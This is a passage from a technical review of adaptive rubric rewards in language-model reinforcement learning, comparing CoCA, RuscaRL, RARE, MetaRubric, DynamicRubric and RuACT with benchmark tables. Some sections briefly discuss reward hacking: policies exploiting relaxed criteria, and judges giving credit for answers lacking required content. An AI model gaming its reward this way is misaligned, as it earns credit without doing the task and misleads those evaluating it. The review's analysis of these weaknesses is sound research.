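| B | met | missed | missed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
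| C | missed | met | missed | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.34 |
| D | missed | missed | missed | 0.5 | 0 | −1.37 |

Under the original rubric, all four answers earn only the 5 points for screening, so every advantage is zero. Under the revised rubric, A has the highest advantage and D the lowest. The average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.4 even though the answers haven't changed.

CoCA changes only the wording of a criterion and keeps its weight. The judge marks all eight answers again, but only on the rewritten criteria. CoCA keeps the other verdicts and recalculates every reward. It then calculates advantages separately for the guided and unguided answers. Guided answers usually score higher, so in a combined group most unguided answers would get negative advantages simply because the policy hadn't seen the rubric.

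Only 14% to 16% of the rewrites achieved their aim, which was to make a criterion separate the unguided answers. But one such criterion is enough to make rewards differ within a group, and the rewrites restored differences in 42% to 45% of the groups that had none. Some of those differences may come from judge errors.

### Teaching the policy what it did with the rubric

Rewriting criteria gives the policy a more useful reward, but it still has to find better answers by trial and error. CoCA adds self-distillation, in which the policy learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. It does this for a prompt only if three conditions hold:

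1. At least one criterion is learnable.
2. At least one guided answer meets every learnable criterion.
3. The best of those guided answers scores higher than the best unguided answer under the revised rubric.

The third condition excludes guided answers that gain one criterion but lose more elsewhere. When all three hold, the teacher copy receives the prompt, the learnable criteria and the best qualifying guided answer. The student copy receives only the prompt. Both then read the best unguided answer and predict each next token. The training loss is

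$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{student}}\big),$$

where $T$ is the length of the unguided answer in tokens and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Reducing the loss moves the student toward the teacher.

In the screening example, the teacher might see a guided answer that advises documenting each assessment. When the unguided answer finishes discussing monitoring, the teacher may give a higher probability to words that begin a sentence about documentation. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce those words when it has only the prompt.

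The student practises on its own unguided answers rather than copying the guided one. This matches the situation after training, when it will have to write without help. For Qwen3-8B, practising on the guided answer gave a HealthBench-Hard score of 42.0, and practising on the unguided answer raised it to 43.8. Also showing the teacher the guided answer raised the score to 46.9.

If any of the three conditions fails, CoCA instead applies GRPO to the guided answers, with the rubric still in the prompt and a tenth of the usual weight. The policy gets better at using the rubric and may later produce an answer that qualifies for distillation. Ordinary GRPO on the unguided answers continues in either case. Training on the guided answers for every prompt, even when distillation was possible, lowered LLMEval-Med scores by 2 to 3 points.

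### Results on seven benchmarks

The team trained three small models on medical, science and counselling prompts and tested them on seven benchmarks. They compared CoCA with several methods, including two that are new here. RuscaRL shows the policy the rubric early in training and then withdraws it. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), from Scale AI, trains the policy only by distillation, without a judge. The table gives the mean scores:

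| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.40 | 50.54 | 40.67 |
| Ranking by a judge without a rubric | 49.98 | 55.51 | 46.77 |
| Rubrics as Rewards (fixed) | 59.36 | 63.98 | 52.98 |
| RuscaRL | 60.41 | 64.64 | 49.74 |
| OnlineRubrics | 59.50 | 65.37 | 54.32 |
| Rubric-guided self-distillation | 43.68 | 49.49 | 42.04 |
| CoCA | 61.87 | 66.41 | 56.08 |

Training with the fixed rubric raised Qwen3-8B's mean score by 13.4 points, and CoCA added another 2.4. CoCA scored 1.0 point higher than OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria by comparing answers.

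Part of CoCA's advantage comes from sampling eight answers per prompt, while the fixed-rubric run sampled four. On the three medical tests, CoCA averaged 55.0 and the fixed rubric 52.0. With eight answers, the fixed rubric averaged 53.6, which reduced CoCA's lead from 3.0 points to 1.4. The paper doesn't report the same check for science or counselling.

DeepSeek-V3.2 served as judge, rewriter and main test grader, which could have favored CoCA. But when three other models graded the medical answers from Qwen3-8B, CoCA still led the fixed rubric with four answers by 2.7 to 4.0 points. It also scored slightly above the untrained model on three non-medical tests of instruction-following, so the medical training didn't cause a general decline there.

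Training for 500 steps took about 51 hours with CoCA and about 25 with the fixed rubric. CoCA reached the fixed rubric's final HealthBench-Hard score by step 250, after 22.5 hours, so it needed half as many steps but saved only about 2.5 hours.

### How much comes from changing the rubric

The team trained Qwen3-8B with different combinations of CoCA's parts and tested it on two medical benchmarks:

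| Rubric changes | Self-distillation | Training on guided answers | HealthBench-Hard | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 41.88 | 49.93 |
| yes | no | no | 46.30 | 48.73 |
| no | yes | no | 42.39 | 50.52 |
| yes | yes | no | 45.01 | 51.12 |
| yes | no | yes | 44.47 | 52.62 |
| no | yes | yes | 43.11 | 50.97 |
| yes | yes | yes | 46.86 | 52.77 |

On HealthBench-Hard, changing the rubric alone gained 4.4 points and distillation alone gained 0.5, compared with 5.0 for the full CoCA method. On LLMEval-Med, changing the rubric alone lowered the score by 1.2 points and distillation alone raised it by 0.6. The full method gained 2.8 points there, mostly because rubric changes and training on guided answers worked well in combination. Removing the rubric changes from the full method lowered the score by 3.8 points on HealthBench-Hard and 1.8 on LLMEval-Med, more than removing either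 of the other parts.

Rubric changes therefore seem to matter more than distillation, but they don't reliably help on their own. Their gain on HealthBench-Hard also looks smaller when the baseline is a fixed rubric with eight answers per prompt, which scored 45.5, only 0.8 points lower than rubric changes alone. The scores have no margins of error and come from one model in one domain, so they don't show exactly how much each component contributed to the 2.4-point gain across all seven benchmarks.

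Xia and colleagues' results suggest that distillation can be useful alongside a reward. Their method, CriPO, keeps the rubric fixed and uses distillation to teach criteria that every answer missed. It also avoids discouraging useful passages in low-scoring answers. Qwen3-4B averaged 72.4 on five medical and science tests with CriPO, compared with 69.1 with ordinary GRPO, 64.2 before training, and 60.1 with distillation alone. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, distillation alone also left both Qwen models below their starting scores, although *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* reports results comparable to judge-based GRPO.

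### Showing the rubric and then withdrawing it (RuscaRL)

RuscaRL, introduced in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), changes how many of the reward criteria are shown to the policy while it writes, but keeps the criteria themselves fixed. The idea comes from scaffolding in education, where a teacher gives a learner support and removes it as the learner improves.

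In a group of $G$ answers, answer $i$ sees this share of the rubric:

$$\lambda_i(t) = \frac{G-i}{G-1}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{125(t-0.2)}},$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. At first, one answer sees the full rubric, one sees none of it, and the others see shares in between. The second factor removes the guidance quickly. It is about 0.92 when training is 18% complete and 0.08 at 22%, so the policy spends most of training without help. GRPO compares all the answers in one group and updates the policy as if it had written each of them from the prompt alone.

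On 500 HealthBench conversations, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.4 before training, 52.0 after ordinary rubric training and 56.4 with RuscaRL. Keeping all of the rubric in the prompt throughout training gave only 36.8, probably because the policy came to depend on the rubric.

Other teams got mixed results with RuscaRL. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, found that it did much worse than ordinary rubric training:

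| Tested by | Model and tests | Fixed rubric | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HealthBench | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, five tests | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, seven tests | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, seven tests | 53.0 | 49.7 |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, eight tests | 67.2 | 58.9 |

The last three teams each proposed a competing method, so they had less reason to tune RuscaRL carefully. Hou and colleagues blame the combined group of guided and unguided answers, in which the guided answers change the advantages of the unguided ones, and performance can collapse when the guidance is removed. Their method keeps guided answers out of that group and stops using them when their advantage levels off, at a point chosen from a trial run. This method averaged 70.5 on the same tests.

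CoCA also keeps the groups separate, but it doesn't withdraw the rubric on a fixed schedule. Each time a prompt comes up, CoCA distills only if the guided answers still meet criteria that the unguided ones miss. Distillation became less frequent during training, especially on counselling prompts, which is consistent with the policy learning to meet those criteria without guidance.

### Does a relaxed criterion reward inadequate work?

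Acknowledging regional differences is easier than asking for the clinician's location and may be less useful, but an answer that does it still earns the criterion's full weight under CoCA. CoCA can therefore deliberately allow full credit for partly met criteria, which the judges studied by Mahmoud and colleagues gave by mistake.

The main defence is that CoCA relaxes a criterion only after all eight answers in the group have failed it, so the relaxed version can't give a partial answer the same credit as a complete one. It only helps the policy move toward the better of several inadequate answers, where the original criterion would have provided no signal.

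This defence doesn't cover trade-offs with other criteria. Suppose a 10-point criterion requires an emergency referral, and CoCA relaxes it to accept any suggestion to see a doctor. An answer that makes only this vague suggestion then outscores one that omits it but fully meets a 5-point criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the same weakness in ordinary weighted sums. Giving relaxed criteria a lower weight would limit the problem, but CoCA doesn't do this. Relaxing a criterion that penalizes a fault carries a similar risk. If all eight answers give dangerous advice, the relaxed version penalizes only the clearest cases.

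CoCA discards the rewritten criteria after each update and starts from the original rubric the next time the prompt comes up. With 4,000 medical prompts and 32 per step, each prompt comes up every 125 steps, or four times in the whole run. If an unguided answer meets the original criterion, CoCA no longer relaxes that criterion. If all eight answers still fail, CoCA can relax it again, so the policy may finish training without ever meeting the original.

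The medical test scores use the original HealthBench rubrics, so relaxed criteria can't inflate them directly. Zhang and colleagues also compared each criterion's state on HealthBench-Hard before and after training. Of the criteria that were too hard for untrained Qwen3-8B, 5.3% became saturated with CoCA and 0.5% with the fixed rubric. The differences were smaller for the other two models, at 1.0 and 2.3 percentage points. But 12.5% of the criteria Qwen3-8B had already mastered left the saturated state under CoCA, compared with 9.0% under the fixed rubric.

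Another language model checked 200 rewrites from each training set and judged that 94% to 98% preserved the original intent. No clinicians checked whether the relaxed standards were safe. The ablations switch tightening and relaxing on or off together, so they don't show whether doing both works better than tightening alone.

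## Testing whether a rubric must change during training (RARE and MetaRubric)

An adaptive rubric can help for two reasons. Its changes may be well timed, so that the policy is scored on each criterion when it can learn from it. Or the changes may just make the rubric better, in which case the improved version would have worked equally well from the first step. CoCA's 2.4-point gain over a fixed rubric fits either explanation. So does DR Tulu's small experiment, since a person could have written the criterion against irrelevant code in advance. If better criteria are the whole explanation, a developer can do one adaptive run and reuse its final rubric.

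Retraining can help separate the effect of a rubric's final criteria from the effect of when the criteria changed. Researchers can train one policy with a changing rubric, then train a fresh copy of the starting model on the final rubric throughout, with the same data, judge and number of steps. If the copy does equally well, the timing added nothing. If it does worse, the policy may need particular criteria at particular times, or it may benefit from any change. Motwani and colleagues' results suggest the second explanation, because adding their criteria in random order worked at least as well as the planned order. This test can't be used on CoCA, which discards its rewrites after every update and so has no final rubric.

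### Why reward curves can't settle the question

Two policies' training rewards are comparable only if both were scored on the same criteria. In *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, the average training reward was 94.8% and 95.8% in two settings with static rubrics, but only 66.9% and 74.2% in two with changing ones. The changing rubrics produce lower scores by design, because the system looks for criteria that at least one current attempt will probably fail. When the team rescored DRACO's attempts on the static rubrics, which had not been used to train it, the score was 91.3%, so most of the gap came from stricter criteria. Relaxing a criterion raises the reward without improving the answers.

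Rescoring on the static rubrics is also biased, since the static runs trained on exactly those criteria. Guan and colleagues make EvoRubric's learning curves comparable by plotting only the scores on each prompt's base rubric, which never changes. But all their policies train on that base rubric, so part of the rise in a curve can still come from reward hacking.

A fair comparison needs prompts and criteria that neither run used in training, and the same judge and instructions for every checkpoint. Ideally, the judge is not the model that wrote the rubrics. The test should also check for faults the rubrics don't cover, like those in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run.

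### Replacing only the saturated criteria

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write complete video scripts from short creative requests, with separate policies for 2D animation, 3D and stop-motion animation, and live action.

In the main version of RARE, each request has its own rubric of three to eight criteria. When all eight current scripts get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and writes a replacement that tests a difference the other criteria don't cover. It replaces at most three criteria at a time and keeps any criterion that every script fails. The judge then rescores the same eight scripts on the new criteria. Each replacement has the same maximum score as the old criterion and stays in the rubric for the next time the request comes up in training.

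In one case, all eight scripts included every requested element. The replacement criterion required the ending to explain the earlier events. One script revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure but didn't explain the supernatural events, so it scored zero.

For testing, GPT-5.4 marked each script from 0 to 2 on twelve fixed measures, such as causal logic and pacing, and the team converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average over the three video types, with four training runs per method:

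| Rubric used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 63.66 |
| One per request, fixed | 71.98 |
| One per request, RARE adds desired qualities | 73.96 |
| One per request, RARE adds penalties for flaws | 75.80 |
| One per request, RARE adds both kinds | 74.63 |
| One per request, DR Tulu's method | 70.37 |
| One per video type, fixed | 72.81 |
| One per video type, RARE | 73.89 |
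| One per video type, Meta Policy Optimization | 71.61 |

Meta Policy Optimization periodically analyzes the policy's scored outputs and merges refinements into a shared rubric. It did worse than a fixed shared rubric, and DR Tulu's method did worse than fixed rubrics for each request. Tian and colleagues adapted both methods to script writing themselves, so the methods' original developers might have got better results. Still, changing the rubric did not help in either case.

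The three per-request versions of RARE follow the same rule for when to replace a criterion and differ only in what the new criterion tests. Penalizing flaws scored 1.84 points higher than rewarding desired qualities, nearly half of the best version's 3.82-point gain over fixed rubrics. The content of the new criteria therefore matters a great deal. Tian and colleagues didn't retrain a policy on the final rubrics, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from timing.

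GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and graded the test scripts, which could have favored RARE, but a small human comparison supports the result. Three raters compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which model wrote them, and the majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13. On two broader tests of writing and general generation, RARE's lead was small (8.34 to 8.26 out of 10 on WritingBench, for example), and each result came from a single run.

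### Testing one revision from a shared checkpoint

The version with one rubric per video type allows a cleaner test. GPT-5.4 revised this rubric five times during training, making easy criteria stricter and simplifying those that were too hard. At the first accepted revision, the team made two copies of the policy and trained each for 20 steps, one with the original rubric and the other with the revised one. Both copies started from the same checkpoint and optimizer state and trained on the same data in the same order.

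Averaged over the three video types, the copy with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points out of 100 on the test after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20. It finished ahead on all three types. Each script can earn 24 raw points, so the final lead is about a fifth of a raw point.

This is good evidence that the revision helped, because almost nothing else differed between the copies. But it doesn't show that a rubric has to keep changing, because both copies trained on fixed rubrics for all 20 steps. The copies separated at steps 22, 18 and 16 for the three video types, about a sixth of the way through the full runs. The experiment doesn't show whether the revised rubric would have worked as well from step 0, or whether the four later revisions added anything. All five revisions together gained 1.08 points by the end of training, so the first may account for much of the benefit, but this comparison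 is rough because the runs differed in length.

### Saturation is often temporary

RARE's case for continued revision rests partly on curves showing how many of the original criteria have ever become saturated. The curves rise throughout training, more steeply later on. A criterion counts as saturated from the first time all eight scripts get full marks on it, so the curves can't fall even if the policy later fails to meet it.

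Tian and colleagues also generated new scripts for 940 earlier replacements and scored them on both the old and the new criteria. The table shows how often at least one of eight scripts lost marks:

| When the team generated the scripts | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first pass through the data | 44.0% | 53.4% |
| End of training | 33.7% | 43.4% |

The new criteria were more informative, but only by about 10 percentage points. Many of the old ones would have affected the advantages again if they had stayed in the rubric, so a fixed rubric loses its training signal more gradually than the curves suggest.

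### Credit for empty claims

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) start from a different problem, which they call Vacuous Credit, where a judge marks a criterion as met even though the answer completely lacks the required information or action. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this depends on the region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines vary by region, but the judge passes it. CoCA deliberately relaxed a similar criterion to accept this kind of answer.

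To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic statements, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. If GPT-5.5 removed all the relevant content in the first test, these results suggest that both judges often respond to an answer's topic or tone.

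MetaRubric therefore asks the judge for three scores on each criterion, all between 0 and 1:

- satisfaction, for whether the answer meets the requirement;
- coverage, for whether the required content is there at all;
- support, for whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up.

Only the lowest of the three scores counts. An answer that gives a wrong sample size gets credit for coverage but not for satisfaction, so it earns little or nothing. For most tasks, a small second model also answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer, and its accuracy adds to the reward. Each training prompt also has a variant that differs in one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, so a generic answer is less likely to satisfy the rubrics for both prompts.

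The rubric changes only between stages of training. Criteria of similar importance form groups, and each criterion's weight is

$$w_k = \omega_h\, e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + 0.1\,(L_g - \bar L),$$

where $\omega_h$ is the base weight for the criterion's importance, $L_g$ is the share of the group's criteria that the policy fails, and $\bar L$ is the average over all groups. If the policy fails 70% of one group and 40% on average, that group's weights rise by about 3%. In the published settings, no weight can move more than about 20% from its base value.

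A model can also propose clearer wording for a criterion. MetaRubric accepts the new wording only if it brings verdicts on held-out answers closer to a reference panel's and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

### Retraining with MetaRubric's final rubric

Fan and Yoon tested whether the final rubric was enough by training a fresh copy of the starting model on it, keeping the rubric fixed. This recovered only 5.0% of the full method's gain on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% of the gain on MMOral-OPG, a test about dental X-rays. They conclude that the sequence of rubric updates is itself valuable.

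The table adds other runs with the same 4-billion-parameter models. The fourth row comes from an ablation, and its scores are calculated from the reported drops.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard accuracy | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO, fixed rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Dr. GRPO, fixed rubric | 13.28 | 25.72 |
| MetaRubric, initial rubric frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Final rubric, frozen from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
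| Full MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |

The paper doesn't specify whether the retraining kept the coverage and support scores, the multiple-choice reward or the paired prompts. If it dropped them, their absence could partly explain the low score, and the fair comparison is with ordinary GRPO using the initial rubric. If it kept them, the fair comparison is with the fourth row. The final rubric did worse than the initial one in both comparisons, so it doesn't seem to be better for training from the start, which favors timing as the explanation.

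But the changes to the rubric seem too small to explain such a large effect. Weights could move by only about a fifth, revisions had to preserve each requirement, and the average HealthBench criterion grew by 5.5 words. Each result also comes from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the differences. It is also unclear how much the criteria were reworded. The settings allow at most one proposed revision per stage, but the paper reports 4,727 revised HealthBench criteria, far more than three passes through the data could produce at that rate.

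In the same table, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, slightly outscored MetaRubric on HealthBench-Hard while using a fixed rubric. It also scored higher on MMOral-OPG with a small Gemma model, 35.42 to 35.10. MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO in every comparison, but in these two, changing the training algorithm helped about as much as changing the rubric.

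### Why AMARIS gave the opposite result

MetaRubric's final rubric, when held fixed, recovered none of the method's gain over the initial rubric. In Wu and colleagues' retraining test, by contrast, AMARIS's fixed final rubric recovered 87% of that method's gain on GPQA-Diamond, all of it on HealthBench and 88% on WritingBench.

The AMARIS test is easier to interpret because the runs differed only in how the rubric changed. AMARIS also had more room to improve its rubric, because a model wrote the initial version from the first batch of answers and AMARIS could add or delete whole criteria. MetaRubric started with physicians' criteria for HealthBench and could only reword and reweight them. More frequent updates didn't reliably help AMARIS, since updating every second step gave slightly better scores on several tests than updating every step.

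EvoRubric's results also suggest that adaptation helps less when the starting rubric is good. When Guan and colleagues replaced the model-written base rubrics with expert-written ones, the static run scored 41.8 on HealthBench and EvoRubric scored 44.6. The gain from adaptation was 2.8 points, down from 6.2 with the model-written rubrics.

### Updating the model that writes the rubrics

A rubric writer can become outdated even if it writes new criteria for every group of answers. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, tests this. An 8-billion-parameter model reads the policy's current answers and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for them. Part of its own reward is

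$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, p_m(1-p_m)}{\sum_m w_m},$$

where $p_m$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $m$. The reward is highest when each criterion splits the answers evenly. Reversing every verdict would leave it unchanged, so the writer also gets a reward for rubrics that correctly order a separate set of already ranked answers.

Policies trained with this writer did better than policies trained with static rubrics from a model with 235 billion parameters:

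| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Qwen3-8B) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Static rubrics | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

The larger model wrote its rubrics from the prompts alone and had no training on ranked answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the criteria.

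A second experiment comes closer to testing whether the rubric must change. The team trained the rubric writer on the untrained policy's answers, used it to improve the policy, and trained the writer further on the improved policy's answers. They then continued training the improved policy with either the old writer or the updated one. The updated writer led to larger gains on all four tests.

However, the updated writer had also received more training. The team gave another copy of the writer extra training on the old answers, and that copy judged answers less accurately than the updated writer. But the team compared the two only as judges. Training the policy with that copy as well would have separated the effect of newer answers from the effect of extra training. The experiment also can't show whether a fixed rubric would have been enough, because even the old writer produces new criteria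 based on the current answers. It tests only whether to update the writer.

DynamicRubric has also been tested in production. WeChat used it to train a model that answers search queries and compared that model with the previous production model in a live experiment. The new model led to statistically significant increases in search volume, time spent and positive user behavior, though WeChat withheld the size of these increases. It now handles all of the service's traffic, tens of millions of requests a day. The experiment shows that the method can produce a model good enough to deploy, but not how much the changing rubrics contributed, because the new model wasn't compared with one trained on fixed rubrics.

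## How large a criterion should be and which part of a long text it should credit

Reweighting or rewriting a rubric won't help much if its criteria work at the wrong scale. A granularity mismatch occurs when the scale at which a criterion judges text differs from the scale of the quality differences that matter or of the stretch of text that receives the reward. These scales are nearly the same in a two-sentence answer but can differ widely in a long report.

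### One report, three mismatches

Suppose a town council asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The model being trained writes eight reports, each about 2,000 words (roughly 2,700 tokens) long.

Under one criterion, a report passes if it discusses the cost of switching. All eight reports have a section on cost, so they all pass. But one gives only the purchase price, while another adds depot wiring and battery replacement and compares the totals over 12 years. The criterion is too broad to distinguish these two reports.

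The council's rubric writer could replace the broad criterion with 20 small ones, such as naming the purchase price and mentioning chargers. A report might meet all 20 and still recommend electric buses because they save money, even though its own cost table shows that they cost more over 12 years. Each criterion checks one detail and none compares the table with the conclusion, so the rubric doesn't measure the quality of the report as a whole.

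Suppose one report is sound except for a 60-word paragraph that uses the buses' summer range to plan winter routes. The judge marks the winter criterion as missed, and the report's reward falls below the group's mean. In basic GRPO, every token then gets the same negative advantage. Training therefore makes the whole report less probable, including a correct cost table, although the faulty paragraph is only 3% of the text.

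Splitting criteria helps tell the cost sections apart, but it can hide a contradiction between sections, and it doesn't stop the penalty for the winter paragraph from also applying to the cost table. Shan and Shao likewise distinguish between breaking a goal into smaller criteria and judging a smaller piece of text. They describe a trade-off in which frequent, local rewards speed up learning but may miss overall quality, while a single reward for the whole text captures it but slows learning.

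### The smallest meaningful unit

Guides to rubric writing usually recommend that each criterion test one thing. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) argue that following this advice literally makes the reward worse. Their rule is that each criterion should test the smallest meaningful unit rather than the smallest possible one. They work at Surge AI, which supplies expert-written training data.

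For example, suppose the correct 12-year cost in the bus report is £14 million, including battery replacement. A rubric writer could split this into four equally weighted criteria: the report gives a total, the total covers 12 years, it includes battery replacement, and it is £14 million. A report that gives a 12-year total of £9 million, including battery replacement, would earn 75% of the credit for a wrong answer, whereas a single criterion requiring the correct total would give it none.

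A criterion can also be too large for the judge, which may pass an answer that meets only part of it, as happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. Mehta and colleagues' rubric writers split criteria that the judge can't mark reliably. To test a criterion, they mark a reference answer by hand and check that the judge agrees. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. The right size may depend on the judge. Shan and Shao cite work suggesting that small judges need more precise criteria, while larger judges can cope with coarser ones.

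The team used these rules to write rubrics for 1,000 training prompts, mostly business writing and scheduling, with 10 to 40 criteria each. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of the prompts and tested it on the rest, as well as on two outside benchmarks of instruction-following. The first row below gives the average share of criteria met, and the other two give the share of tasks passed:

| Test | Before training | After training |
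|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge | 41.1% | 51.2% |

The gains on outside benchmarks make it unlikely that the policy merely learned the quirks of these rubrics. But the experiment doesn't test the rule about size, because the team never trained a policy on smaller or larger versions of the same criteria. The expert rubric writers, the attention to what the user really wanted, or the tested judge could also explain the improvement. Mehta and colleagues leave separating these effects to future work. The results come from a single training run, and the paper doesn't report answer length.

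In this experiment the reward is the fraction of criteria met, so splitting a requirement into four criteria makes it count four times as much as a requirement written as one. The fraction can be high even when reports often fail to meet every criterion. If a report has a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, and the criteria are independent, it has only a 36% chance of meeting all 20.

### Splitting a criterion until few answers meet it

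In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use sample answers, rather than a writer's sense of what is meaningful, to decide when a criterion is too broad. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, has a language model split any criterion that more than two of the sample answers meet. The model applies the same test to the resulting criteria and splits them again if necessary. A filter removes criteria that are redundant or that favor lower-quality answers.

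This is a much stricter test than saturation. If four of eight bus reports include battery replacement, that criterion already separates them as evenly as possible, but the method would still split it. Repeated splitting could end in details that only one or two reports happen to contain, so the method depends heavily on its filter. RubricHub also adds finer criteria, but gets them by comparing two strong answers.

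Splitting a criterion can also give one topic too much weight. If the cost criterion becomes three criteria that nearly always get the same verdict, cost counts almost three times. Shen and colleagues correct for this with "whitened uniform" weights, which reduce the influence of criteria whose verdicts are correlated. In the usual form of whitening, three criteria whose verdicts correlate at 0.8 with each other would each get about 0.62 times the weight of an independent criterion, so together they would count as about 1.9 criteria instead of 3.

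The team reports that these weights make a judge more accurate and the rubrics more effective as rewards. This supports correcting for overlap, but it doesn't show how large a criterion should be, because the full method filters and reweights criteria as well as splitting them. The splitting rule also ignores length, so it treats a criterion that two short answers meet the same way as one that two long reports meet.

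### Splitting a saturated criterion without raising its weight

*RuACT* (2026), from Zhejiang University and Huawei, splits criteria during training, but only when they are saturated, meaning that all the sampled answers to a prompt meet them or all miss them. While Qwen3-4B trained on the medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*, all eight answers met 35.7% of the criteria and all eight missed another 25.2%. A separate judge then gave each answer a graded score on saturated criteria and, on 71% of them, found differences in quality that the original verdicts had hidden.

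For each prompt, the method selects up to three saturated criteria and treats each one as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to five finer criteria from the prompt and the original criterion, without seeing the answers.
2. The training judge marks all eight answers on each proposal. The method discards any proposal that all the answers meet or all of them miss.
3. If too few proposals remain, the model gets one more attempt, with information about which ones failed.
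4. Up to three finer criteria join the reward. No prompt can have more than three in use at once.

The original criterion keeps half of its weight, and the finer ones share the other half. With $m$ finer criteria, criterion $j$ adds this much to the reward of answer $i$:

$$\frac{w_j}{W}\left(\frac{v_{ij}}{2} + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} v_{ijk}\right),$$

where $W$ is the total positive weight and $v_{ijk}$ is the verdict on finer criterion $k$. If the bus rubric's cost criterion is worth 5 points, three finer criteria would be worth 0.83 points each. A report that discusses cost but meets none of them earns 2.5 points, and one that meets all three earns 5. Cost never counts for more than 5 points, however many finer criteria there are.

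In a published example, the prompt asks which muscles people use to breathe out. All eight answers explained that the abdominal muscles raise the pressure in the abdomen. Three finer criteria each covered a particular muscle. Two answers met one of these criteria, and four answers met each of the other two.

In this example, one answer earned credit for all three muscles by explaining that two of them compress the abdominal cavity and the third raises abdominal pressure. Another answer made the same points in almost the same words and earned no credit for any of them. At least some of the new differences therefore seem to be judge errors, and the filter can't remove them because it keeps any criterion on which the verdicts vary.

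The team checked whether the new differences reflected quality by asking an independent judge to rate 2,400 answers. They counted how often the reward and this judge ranked two answers the same way, with half credit when the rewards tied:

| Criteria | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| Original and finer | 88.9% | 60.8% |
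| Original and finer, shuffled | 90.4% | 53.6% |

Shuffling the finer criteria separated slightly more pairs but reduced agreement, so the matched criteria contain real information about quality, though only a modest amount. Splitting the criteria let the reward rank more pairs, but by a rough calculation that removes the half credit for ties, it ranked about 62% of the separated pairs correctly both before and after the split.

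### What splitting added to training

*RuACT* also has a second part for criteria that every answer misses. Adding such a criterion to the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1% to 91%, so the method uses distillation to teach the policy to meet it without help. As in Zhang and colleagues' method, this happens only when a guided answer outscores every unguided one. The table gives average scores on four medical and science tests after 200 steps:

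| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 52.8 |
| Fixed rubric | 45.0 | 56.5 |
| Reweighted criteria, similar to POW3R | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| Splitting only | 47.0 | 57.3 |
| Distillation only | 46.3 | 57.6 |
| Splitting and distillation | 47.2 | 59.1 |

Splitting alone gained 1.9 points over the fixed rubric for the smaller model and 0.8 points for the larger one. For the larger model, it did no better than reweighting. When a different judge graded the same answers, the gains over the fixed rubric were 2.0 and 1.1 points.

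Splitting criteria into finer ones kept most of its benefit without first filtering out those that don't separate the current answers. On the two medical tests, the larger model averaged 45.6 with the fixed rubric, 47.1 with filtered splitting and 46.8 with unfiltered splitting. This was despite 64% of all proposed criteria getting the same verdict for every answer. The team concludes that only finer criteria that separate the current answers are useful, which fits the mathematics of GRPO.

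The splitting-only run comes closer than ComplexConstraints to testing criterion size alone, because it kept the prompts, the original criteria and the weight of each topic the same. Still, the finer criteria can require details that the original did not include, and they change throughout training. Training a policy from the start on a fixed rubric of equally fine criteria would help separate the effect of size from the effects of added content and timing. The team limited answers to 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, and questions like the one about breathing need far fewer.

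### Criterion-Aware Credit Assignment

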